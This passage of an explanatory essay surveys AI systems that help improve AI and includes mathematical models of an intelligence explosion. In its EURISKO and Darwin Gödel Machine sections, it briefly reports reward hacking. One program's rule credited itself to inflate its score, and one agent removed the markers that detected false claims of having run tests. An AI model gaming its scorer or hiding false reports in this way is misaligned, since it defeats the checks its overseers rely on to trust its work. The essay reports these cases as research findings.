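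Skipping the pre-training is a serious flaw in the replication, since learning from earlier chips was the main point of the method. Google's own figures, however, come from secret designs. The dispute is about whether a neural network places blocks better than older programs do. Either way, a narrow program now does work that once took engineers months. AlphaChip runs on the chips it helps to design, so it does benefit from its own work. But a new chip takes years to arrive and mainly lets the network do the same job faster.

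### Searching for faster algorithms

Better algorithms reach AI systems much sooner than better chips because a company can install new software overnight. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The standard method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

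AlphaTensor, which Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2022, treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a single-player game. Each move adds one multiplication to the method, and the game ends when the method gives the right product, so fewer moves are better. The researchers chose the game and its scoring, and a neural network learned to play it. It found a method for 4 × 4 matrices that needs 47 multiplications, but this works only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0, which neural networks don't use. When the researchers scored methods by their measured speed on a particular chip, AlphaTensor found some that multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster on it than the standard method. A faster method for ordinary matrices could also speed up AlphaTensor's own training, though it would not itself improve how the network chooses moves.

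A sister program, AlphaDev, searched for short sequences of machine instructions. Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind scored each sequence by whether it sorted test inputs correctly and how fast it ran. In 2023 they reported a routine for sorting three numbers with 17 instructions instead of 18, along with other small routines that are now part of a standard library for the programming language C++. Sorting became up to 70% faster for lists of five items but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. Because so many programs sort data, even these small gains save a lot of computing. They barely speed up AlphaDev itself, which spends its time on other operations.

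### Searching for better neural networks

Some programs search directly for better AI. In neural architecture search, a program chooses how many layers a network has and how they connect. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published an early version in 2016. One network proposed designs, and the system trained each design to recognise small images and tested it on images it had not seen. The first network learned from these test scores. The search trained 12,800 networks on 800 graphics processors, and the best network was about as accurate as the best human design of the time.

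Later versions of neural architecture search needed much less computing power and produced widely used image models. But Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar showed in 2019 that choosing designs at random often worked about as well as more sophisticated searches, because the options people had given the search were already good. The image-recognition networks found this way also couldn't design other networks, so they never replaced the program that proposed the designs.

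An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's connections during training, and a program can learn this rule. In 2016, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a small network to act as an optimiser, scoring it on how quickly errors fell. It outperformed hand-written rules on tasks similar to those it was trained on. Luke Metz and colleagues made a much larger attempt in 2022 with VeLO, which took about 4,000 TPU-months to train. It worked well on many tasks without tuning, but less well on very large models and long training runs.

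A learned optimiser is itself a neural network, so it can train other learned optimisers. Metz and colleagues tried this in 2021 with a population of optimisers that began with random settings and trained one another. Progress was slow at first, then quickened for a while because better optimisers were better at training others. But this loop could improve only one skill, and the researchers still chose the training tasks and the measure of success. None of the optimisers could invent a new kind of network.

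### AlphaEvolve

AlphaTensor could search for matrix recipes and nothing else. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, presented a system that can search for almost any program whose quality a computer can measure. The user supplies a working first version, however crude, and a function that scores any later version. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
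2. It asks one of Google's Gemini language models to suggest a change.
3. It runs the changed program and scores it.
4. It stores the program and its score in the database.

The scorer checks programs as Lean checks proofs. The system combines a general language model, which proposes programs, with a narrow test of them. AlphaEvolve performed worse when Novikov and colleagues replaced the mixture of models with a single small one, or when they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of letting it build on earlier results.

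The most famous result was a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's. Unlike AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method, it works with ordinary numbers, but its intermediate steps use complex numbers, and each complex multiplication usually requires at least three ordinary ones. Jean-Guillaume Dumas and colleagues published a version without complex numbers soon afterwards. The gain for Gemini came from a different, less well-known search.

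A chip has a small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units, so a program that multiplies large matrices has to cut them into tiles that fit. The best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices, and engineers had written rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, scoring each candidate by how long the multiplication took on real TPUs. The engineers collected matrix shapes from actual users and held back half of them for testing. The new rule made the operation 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These figures imply that the operation took up about a twentieth of the training time. Novikov and colleagues estimate that the search took days where engineers had needed several months, although the accompanying announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineers' time as weeks.

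Another search concerned Google's data centres, where a scheduler assigns each job to a machine. If a machine runs out of processors while it still has plenty of memory, the memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve scored candidate rules in a simulator that Google had built from records of past workloads. The winning rule fits on one line. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processors that the job needs, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is then

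−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other criteria. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free, *m* is only 0.125 and the score is −4.875. The rule picks the first machine, because the job would leave the second with 56 gigabytes and only two processors to use them. According to Novikov and colleagues, this recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power on average, or about one machine in every 143. The evidence is good, since measurements after the rule went live agreed with the simulator.

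AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a central operation in language models, by 32%, and removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. Other design software independently found the same redundancy later in the process, so the finished chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's changes, and one of those changes made Gemini cheaper to train, so Gemini has helped improve its own training. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say that each cycle of this feedback loop takes months. A 1% saving makes the next Gemini slightly cheaper, or slightly better for the same money, but not noticeably better at proposing changes, and engineers can't make the same saving twice. Novikov and colleagues suggest a more direct method, training the next Gemini on the improved answers that AlphaEvolve gets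 from the current one, but they had not yet tried it.

### What followed AlphaEvolve

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that TPU designers were using the system regularly and that it had taken two days to find better rules for what a cache, a small store of recently used data, should discard. Earlier efforts had taken people months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Jeff Dean added that a circuit from AlphaEvolve, "so counterintuitive yet efficient", is now in the silicon of the next TPUs. He didn't identify the circuit, so it may or may not be the one that other tools had also simplified. These are all Google's own claims about a product it sells. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a preview for Google's cloud customers and noted in July 2026 that the system had become generally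 available.

Other groups have built similar systems, which makes the approach easier to trust. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Several groups have gone after the same target as Google, the low-level routines (kernels) on which AI models spend their time:

- At Meta, *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports routines that run 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads, with development time cut from weeks to hours. It presents this as matching expert programmers, not surpassing them.
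- *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), on training DeepSeek's V4 models with Huawei's Ascend chips, reports that better tile sizes alone cut the time of a common matrix multiplication by 6.55%.
- *Waypoint* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve, to find quick rules for tile sizes on ordinary processors. An exhaustive search by another program supplied the right answers to score against, and the researchers wrote six starting programs.

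The gains range from a few per cent to a factor of two, largely because some routines were better tuned to begin with. A routine that experts have tuned for years has less room for improvement than one written last month for a new chip.

People chose the goal in every one of these projects. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians and other specialists use AlphaEvolve, found that specifying a goal took many months, because users had to discover which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. They often realized they had left something out only when the system produced a useless solution that scored well. Automating the search has therefore moved much of the human effort into building the scorer.

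### EURISKO, a program that changed its own rules

A program that can improve other programs might also be able to improve itself. Douglas Lenat tried to build one that could at Stanford, starting in the late 1970s. His earlier program, AM, had used rules of thumb to discover mathematical concepts, such as prime numbers, but it stopped making discoveries when the concepts became too advanced for its rules. His next program, EURISKO, could study, change and combine its own rules of thumb.

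EURISKO's best-known success came in the war game Traveller, in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Lenat entered its fleets in the American championship in 1981 and 1982 and won both times, the second time after the organisers changed the rules. The program fought simulated battles overnight, and in the morning Lenat went through the results and threw out the bad ideas. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%. He also used EURISKO to look for new three-dimensional circuit structures, so it too did some work on machine design.

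Unlike the later systems, EURISKO kept its own score. It gave each rule a number for its worth, which rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery. One new rule soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that it only looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of contributors. He had to move part of the code to where the program could not change it. Four decades later, *SLAI T-Rex* described the same precaution for a kernel-writing agent, which could read its accuracy test but not edit it.

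EURISKO stalled less because of cheating than because Lenat had to supply a well-chosen notation for its rules in each new field. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown concluded that AM had owed much of its success to such a notation, the programming language Lisp. Short pieces of Lisp correspond closely to simple mathematical ideas, so a small random change to one often yields another sensible idea. As the ideas became more complicated, the code grew longer and random changes mostly produced nonsense. Lenat decided that programs lacked general knowledge of the world and spent the rest of his career on Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down.

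### Agents that rewrite themselves

Language models usually suggest changes that make sense, which is much of what EURISKO lacked. In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues used a language model in the Self-Taught Optimizer. They began with a short program, the improver, that uses the model to generate several possible improvements to a given piece of code and returns the version with the highest score. Then they gave the improver its own code to improve, and judged each new version by how well it improved programs for a set of other tasks. They chose those tasks and wrote the scoring functions themselves.

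With GPT-4 as the language model, the improver got better over several rounds and produced known search strategies such as genetic algorithms. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it got worse. The improver rewrote its own few dozen lines of code, but the language model stayed the same and determined whether the improver got better or worse.

The next attempt began from a much older design. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Theorem provers can show that two circuits behave identically, but nobody can prove that an extra search tool will make a language model better at fixing software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore dropped the proof and tested each change instead. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with two simple tools, and then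 repeats a cycle 80 times:

1. It selects an agent from an archive of all working versions so far.
2. Another language model reads the agent's failures on a programming benchmark and proposes one improvement.
3. The agent makes this change to its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The selection rule favours agents that score well and have few working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no offspring and 0.1 if it has four. One that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no offspring has a weight of about 0.05, so the system sometimes selects low-scoring agents too. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their parents.

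On SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from Python projects, the score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and pick the best. These changes also helped when the agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one in the experiment. With that model, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

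Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with one component removed, which gives a rare measurement of how much it helps when the improved system makes the next improvements. These scores come from smaller sets of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent continues | 23.0% | 14.0% |

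In the second row, the agents get better at fixing software, but the starting agent still makes all the changes to them. The SWE-bench score rose by 19 points in this version and by another 11 in the full system, where the improved agents make the changes. In the full system, 51% of the new agents could still edit code, against 32.5% when the starting agent made the changes, so better agents seemed to be better at producing agents. But the full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, more than twice as much as the other versions. Zhang and colleagues found little variation between runs on the cheaper Polyglot test, but the size of the difference on SWE-bench is less certain.

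People built the benchmarks and the selection rule, and the system could not change them. It also could not retrain the language model, which limited what better tools could achieve. Cheating occurred again in a side experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming that they had run tests. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that took part in the work, reported that one agent scored perfectly by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims.

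Later systems let the agent change more of itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the success of all its descendants as well as its own score. It does this because an agent can be good at fixing software without being good at producing better agents, whereas the original system's design assumed that the two go together. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

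In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an AI coding agent a simpler job that was closer to real AI research: finding ways to train a small language model faster (Fortune, 2026). For two days, the agent repeatedly changed the training code, trained the model for five minutes and kept the change if the model's error went down. It ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes worth keeping. Together they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

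Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand, and the agent caught mistakes he had missed. Schmid, in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, points out that this was not a controlled study, and that the agent could edit only one file and could not change the data or the evaluation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists the experiment, along with AlphaTensor and the learned optimisers, among the minor examples of AI partly automating AI research. Karpathy's improved model was about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, and could not have run the experiments itself. The agent that ran them did not get better at research over the two days.

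## The mathematics of the feedback loop

In Good's argument, unlike in Karpathy's experiment, every improvement that the AI researchers find helps with the next round of research. Better AI adds research labour, but each further improvement is harder to find because earlier researchers have already found the easy ones. An equation from economics shows what determines which effect is stronger.

### From steady growth to Jones's equation

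Most of these models describe the growth of algorithmic efficiency, *A*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines *A* as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of capability. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable system with half the computing power, *A* doubles. In the paper's example, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure *A* rose 700-fold.

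The simplest kind of feedback is growth in proportion to size:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*

The left-hand side is the speed at which *A* rises, and *k* is a constant. The speed doubles when *A* doubles, so *A* grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest or a population of animals with plenty to eat.

Nothing guarantees that research works like this. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a more flexible equation for technology in general:

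d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

Here *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The behaviour of the equation depends on the other two symbols:

- λ measures how much extra simultaneous researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.
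- β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises. If β is 0, a given team raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.7, each doubling of efficiency cuts the team's percentage growth to about 62% of what it was.

If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, the number of researchers has to rise about 2.6-fold with every doubling of efficiency for the doublings to continue at a steady rate. If β is 0.35 instead, a 1.6-fold increase is enough. With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows in both cases. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord, recounts Jones's explanation for the long exponential rise of technology: better technology allowed the population to keep growing, and the larger population supplied more researchers.

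### When AI supplies the labour

AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, *C*. If efficiency doubles, the same hardware provides twice as much research labour:

*L* = *CA*

Putting *CA* in place of *L* in Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β)

AI labour raises the exponent of *A* from 1−β to 1−β+λ. If λ equals β, the exponent is 1 and growth is exponential. If λ exceeds β, progress speeds up even though neither the human workforce nor computing power grows. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows.

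Economists usually express the same condition as a ratio. The returns to research effort, *r*, are the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, and in this model *r* = λ/β. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the labour available for research, so successive rounds of improvement get larger if *r* is above 1 and smaller if *r* is below 1.

Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent 1+λ−β, not for λ/β. The two quantities differ, but both have a threshold of 1. For example, when λ is 0.5 and β is 0.35, λ/β is 1.43 and the exponent is 1.15.

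The exponent also determines how the doubling time changes. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Let λ be 0.5 and the first doubling take 6 months. Each doubling then takes about 0.90 times as long as the one before if β is 0.35, and about 1.15 times as long if β is 0.7. All times in the table are in months.

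| Doubling | Efficiency afterwards | β = 0.35: this doubling | β = 0.35: total so far | β = 0.7: this doubling | β = 0.7: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 4 times | 5.4 | 11.4 | 6.9 | 12.9 |
| 3rd | 8 times | 4.9 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 20.8 |
| 4th | 16 times | 4.4 | 20.7 | 9.1 | 29.9 |
| 5th | 32 times | 4.0 | 24.6 | 10.4 | 40.4 |
| 10th | 1,024 times | 2.4 | 39.3 | 20.9 | 121.1 |

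In the accelerating case (β = 0.35), the doubling times start at 6 months and shrink by a constant factor *q*, so they sum to 6/(1−*q*), or about 61 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into about five years, so the growth is singular. In the fading case (β = 0.7), the total time grows without limit. Progress never stops, and efficiency eventually grows roughly as the fifth power of time, but the twentieth doubling takes almost seven years, compared with 25 days in the accelerating case.

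Even so, research speeds up only gradually for most of those five years. After ten doublings, which take more than three years, it is still less than three times as fast as at the start.

The value of *r* determines whether growth accelerates, but the difference λ−β determines how sharply. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which are averages of very uncertain estimates for three areas of AI research. Their *r* is 1.39, slightly lower than in the accelerating case in the table, yet each doubling takes only 76% as long as the last. Starting from a first doubling of 4.5 months, they find that nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The case in the table takes 22 doublings and four and a half years to speed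 up tenfold.

A λ of 1.40 is also odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress. In Jones's equation, λ is normally assumed to be at most 1, because people get in one another's way. One of the first people to model the loop suggested that machines might not have this problem.

### Solomonoff and Moravec

In the best-known example of singular growth, computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and AI systems running on these computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. All the doublings are over within four years, since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4.

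In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of Good's argument, David Chalmers (2010) calls this a "speed explosion" and credits the idea to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. Chalmers treats it as logically independent of the intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. The series comes from a 1996 article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes. In Jones's terms, it assumes that researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1) and that ideas never become harder to find (β = 0), and few people would accept either assumption for research on real chips.

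Solomonoff's own, less tidy calculation in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) began with the fact that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He assumed that the percentage rate of improvement is proportional to the size of the computer science community, and that once machines match human researchers, people can enlarge the community by buying more machines. As prices fall, a given budget buys more artificial researchers, who then make prices fall faster.

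He calculated how long the community would take to become infinite at three levels of spending. If the yearly budget would buy, at the initial prices, as much capacity as the entire human community has, it takes about 4½ years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21½. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because even a few machines speed up the fall in prices, so each later purchase buys more capacity.

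Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He remarked that equations in science have usually stopped being valid near an infinity, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. In an afterthought, he suggested that a machine with *n* times the capacity would be much more than *n* times as productive. Human scientists exchange ideas through the narrow channel of speech, while the parts of one large machine can access each other completely and rapidly. This is an argument for a λ above 1, though he had no measurements to support it.

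In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) asked how much of this depended on optimistic assumptions. He first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, computing speed grows exponentially. If computers add it instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, computing speed in the model becomes infinite in a finite time.

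Moravec thought this too generous, because new inventions often replace old ones instead of multiplying their effect, so he tried weaker links between knowledge and computing power. When computing power is proportional to knowledge, growth is only exponential. But to his surprise, the singularity returns even if each computer's power and the number of computers both rise only in proportion to knowledge, because total computing power then rises as the square of knowledge.

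In *Re: Hans Moravec*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (1999) quotes an objection from the programmer Hal Finney, who had done similar mathematics. Finney argued that knowledge could not keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, along with "friction" from coordinating ever more computers and people. These objections correspond to β and λ. Both are sound, but they only reduce the exponent of *A*, and growth in the model is still singular unless that exponent falls to 1 or below.

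Moravec (2003) made this threshold explicit in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. Any exponent above 1 gives a singularity, but the closer the exponent is to 1, the later the singularity comes. If growth starts at the same rate, it takes ten times as long to arrive with an exponent of 1.1 as with an exponent of 2. He also found an exception, in which the speed of progress is proportional to *A* times (1 + log *A*) and growth outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite.

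That is a narrow target in a smooth equation like Jones's, though there could be reasons for hitting it. Ord suggests that each AI researcher's contribution might rise with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because each benefits slightly from the others' results. Multiplying that contribution by the number of researchers gives a formula much like Moravec's. But even slight diminishing returns could push the process off the target, so Ord would treat this case as a minor point if the loop really were smooth.

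### Why steps matter

Jones's equation treats research as if every new idea improved all the AI researchers the moment one of them had it. Ord objects that real feedback loops go in steps. A company has to develop and train a new system before using it to work on the next one, and the old system does the research in the meantime. He compares this to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel between them. A smooth equation is good enough for steps that short, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

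The generation time is the time it takes to go once round the loop. Ord proves that growth in steps is singular if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, however many generations there are.
2. The gains in *A* from successive generations add up to more than any limit.

The proof has three cases. If only finitely many generations fit before a given date, *A* is finite on that date because each generation adds a finite amount. If infinitely many fit but their gains add up to a finite total, *A* stays below that total. If infinitely many fit and their gains add up without limit, *A* passes every level before that date.

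Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the generations take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, and each one multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. Starting from 1, *A* goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then a 620-digit number. Yet the growth isn't singular, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite sum. In the second, generation *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. A million generations add only about 14, but this growth is singular because all the generations together take about 100 years and the gains have no limit.

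Shrinking the steps is therefore what produces singular growth. The gain per step doesn't need to increase at all.

Growth can be faster than exponential even if every generation takes the same time. Suppose each generation takes six months, and efficiency doubles in the first, quadruples in the second, and rises by factors of 16 and 256 in the next two. The number of doublings per generation is then 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the average doubling time falls from six months to three, then to about six weeks and three weeks. After two years efficiency has risen 32,768-fold, and it remains finite at every later date because each six-month generation adds a finite number of doublings. Efficiency would become infinite after a year if each individual doubling took half as long as the one before, since 6 + 3 + 1½ + … = 12 months.

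For this reason Ord argues that companies should measure generation times separately from doubling times, and that governments might require them to report the figures. A rising growth rate does not prove that a singularity is coming. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, the measure would still never become infinite. In smooth models with a constant exponent, all faster-than-exponential growth is also singular, so those models make singular growth look much easier to achieve than it is.

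### Training runs of about three months

The longest step in the software loop is usually training. Chan and colleagues note that a training run for a leading model can take three months or more. If every generation needed such a run and nobody could shorten it, there would be at most four generations a year. By Ord's theorem, growth then could not be singular, however capable the AI researchers became.

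Growth could still be very fast. In the accelerating case from the table, efficiency becomes infinite in month 61 if improvement is smooth. If better AI researchers instead arrive only every three months, with each batch using all the algorithms found up to then, efficiency reaches about 250,000 times its initial level after five years and more than a billion times after six. An intelligence explosion in the loose sense doesn't require the mathematical infinity that Ord's theorem rules out.

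Developers can also shorten training runs. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes the obvious way. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can normally train a more capable model in the same three months. It could instead train a model as capable as the previous one with half the computation, in half the time.

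The company can't use the same efficiency gain both to shorten training and to speed up software progress. Forethought's central estimate is that efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Halving the training time as well takes one more doubling, for a total of about six. The delay is therefore modest if acceleration was going to be gradual. If a single doubling would have been enough to double the pace, the company now needs two, so retraining slows the most explosive scenarios most.

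The calculation assumes that training can always run on more chips at once, and Forethought concedes that retraining could be a much bigger obstacle if that assumption is wrong. Making runs very short also takes a great deal of progress. If training time halves once every six doublings of efficiency, cutting a 90-day run to one day takes about 39 doublings, which multiplies efficiency by more than 500 billion.

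Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model of what happens if AI takes over the research suddenly, before anyone has shortened the training runs. In the model, software progress starts at about ten times its early-2025 speed. The table gives the number of months until efficiency becomes infinite.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Runs start at 100 days | Runs start at 30 days |
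|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining roughly triples the time if the initial run took 100 days, and doubles it if the run took 30. The comparison between columns is more trustworthy than the dates. The model lets computing power improve the AI continuously instead of in separate generations, so it can reach an infinity that would be impossible with real training runs, which have a minimum length.

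Some improvements do not require a full new training run. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can improve the same model repeatedly through post-training, the shorter stages of training that follow the main run. Forethought also lists better prompts, better tools and ways to run a model more cheaply, all of which can take effect almost immediately. If these improvements were large enough, they could allow very fast progress.

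Ord doubts that the quickest loops can achieve much on their own. An agent might redesign its own tools and instructions in seconds, but these account for only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects the gains to run out quickly unless the underlying model improves too. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits this view because its agents rewrote their own tools but depended on a language model they could not change. In one of the slowest loops, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

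### Efficiency is not intelligence

In all these equations *A* measures efficiency, whereas Good was concerned with intelligence. Ord observes that the standard model describes a labour explosion, in which the same hardware does more and more work of the same quality. He regards this model as something like a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also try to make their successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that helped more.

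But the step *L* = *CA* can also overstate research labour. Chan and colleagues distinguish between efficiency in running AI systems and efficiency in training them. If systems need less compute to run, a company can run proportionally more of them, and the step is sound. If they need less compute to train, the company gets a more capable system rather than more systems. The model then assumes that research labour rises in proportion to training efficiency, which Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable". The existing estimates of *r* are based on training efficiency, so using them in the model relies on this less secure assumption.

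The assumption matters a good deal. In the accelerating case, research labour has to rise 1.6-fold with every doubling of efficiency to keep the pace steady, and the model has AI double it. If a doubling of efficiency added only 50% to the labour, the same λ and β would produce slowing progress. The error could also go the other way. Even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, so a gain in capability may be worth more than the model allows. (The equation also assumes that AI does all the research, and a human share of the work could hold it back.)

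The choice of measure can even create a singularity where nothing remarkable happens. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system's error rate falls to zero on a certain date, this average becomes infinite, even though the system has only become 100% reliable at one kind of task and might still be unable to learn a new skill. Chess is a milder example, since programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a given opponent.

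### Every curve meets a limit

Chan and colleagues state that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because AI will run into physical and computational limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that, after AI has automated AI research, efficiency can rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching such limits. In the accelerating case, a ceiling at 6 orders of magnitude would stop the process after about 53 months, with research about eight times as fast as at the start. A ceiling at 16 would stop it only about seven months later, with research about 250 times as fast as at the start.

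The ceiling needn't be the greatest possible intelligence, and Ord lists several lower ones. The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm of another kind, the best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and some skills may be impossible to learn from the available data. An explosion could therefore end with systems that are very capable but far from perfect, and explosions with different starting points could end at different levels.

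A minimum generation time would be a separate limit, and it could take effect long before any ceiling. If no doubling in the speed explosion can take less than three months, the first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and each later one takes 3. After four years, when speed would have become infinite in the original version, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 every year, rather than becoming infinite.

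Ord considers a course like this quite plausible for AI. Progress would start out exponential at a pace set by human researchers, then become faster than exponential while AI cuts the generation time. Once the generation time stops falling, progress would be exponential again, at machine speed, and then level off as the system nears a ceiling. The middle stretch could still be dangerous. If automation made AI progress ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, society would have to cope with a decade of advances each year.

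It would be hard to tell during such a process which kind of growth was under way. Whether growth is singular depends on the entire curve, including the part that hasn't happened yet, and λ and β need not stay constant along it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that acceleration at one moment doesn't imply acceleration later, for example if AI can do only some parts of the research and a shortage of human labour begins to hold back the rest. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested equations like Jones's mostly on technologies that improved by a few per cent a year, far slower than the growth in question here. A measured *r* above 1 is therefore evidence of acceleration over the range of the data. Ord would also measure how *r* is changing, and how quickly and how far the generation time can fall.

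## How much machines now speed up AI research

The equations of the feedback loop describe a stage at which AI systems do all the research. No company had reached that stage by late 2026. AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies, but people still directed the work. For now, researchers can try to measure uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises a researcher's or engineer's output. With an uplift of 2, a person does two days' work in one. Published estimates range from below 1 to about 13, and the highest come from the weakest methods.

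### Randomised trials

The cleanest way to measure uplift is to randomly assign when people may use AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran such a trial in early 2025, which *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, most programmers chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

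The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a 39% cut, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%.

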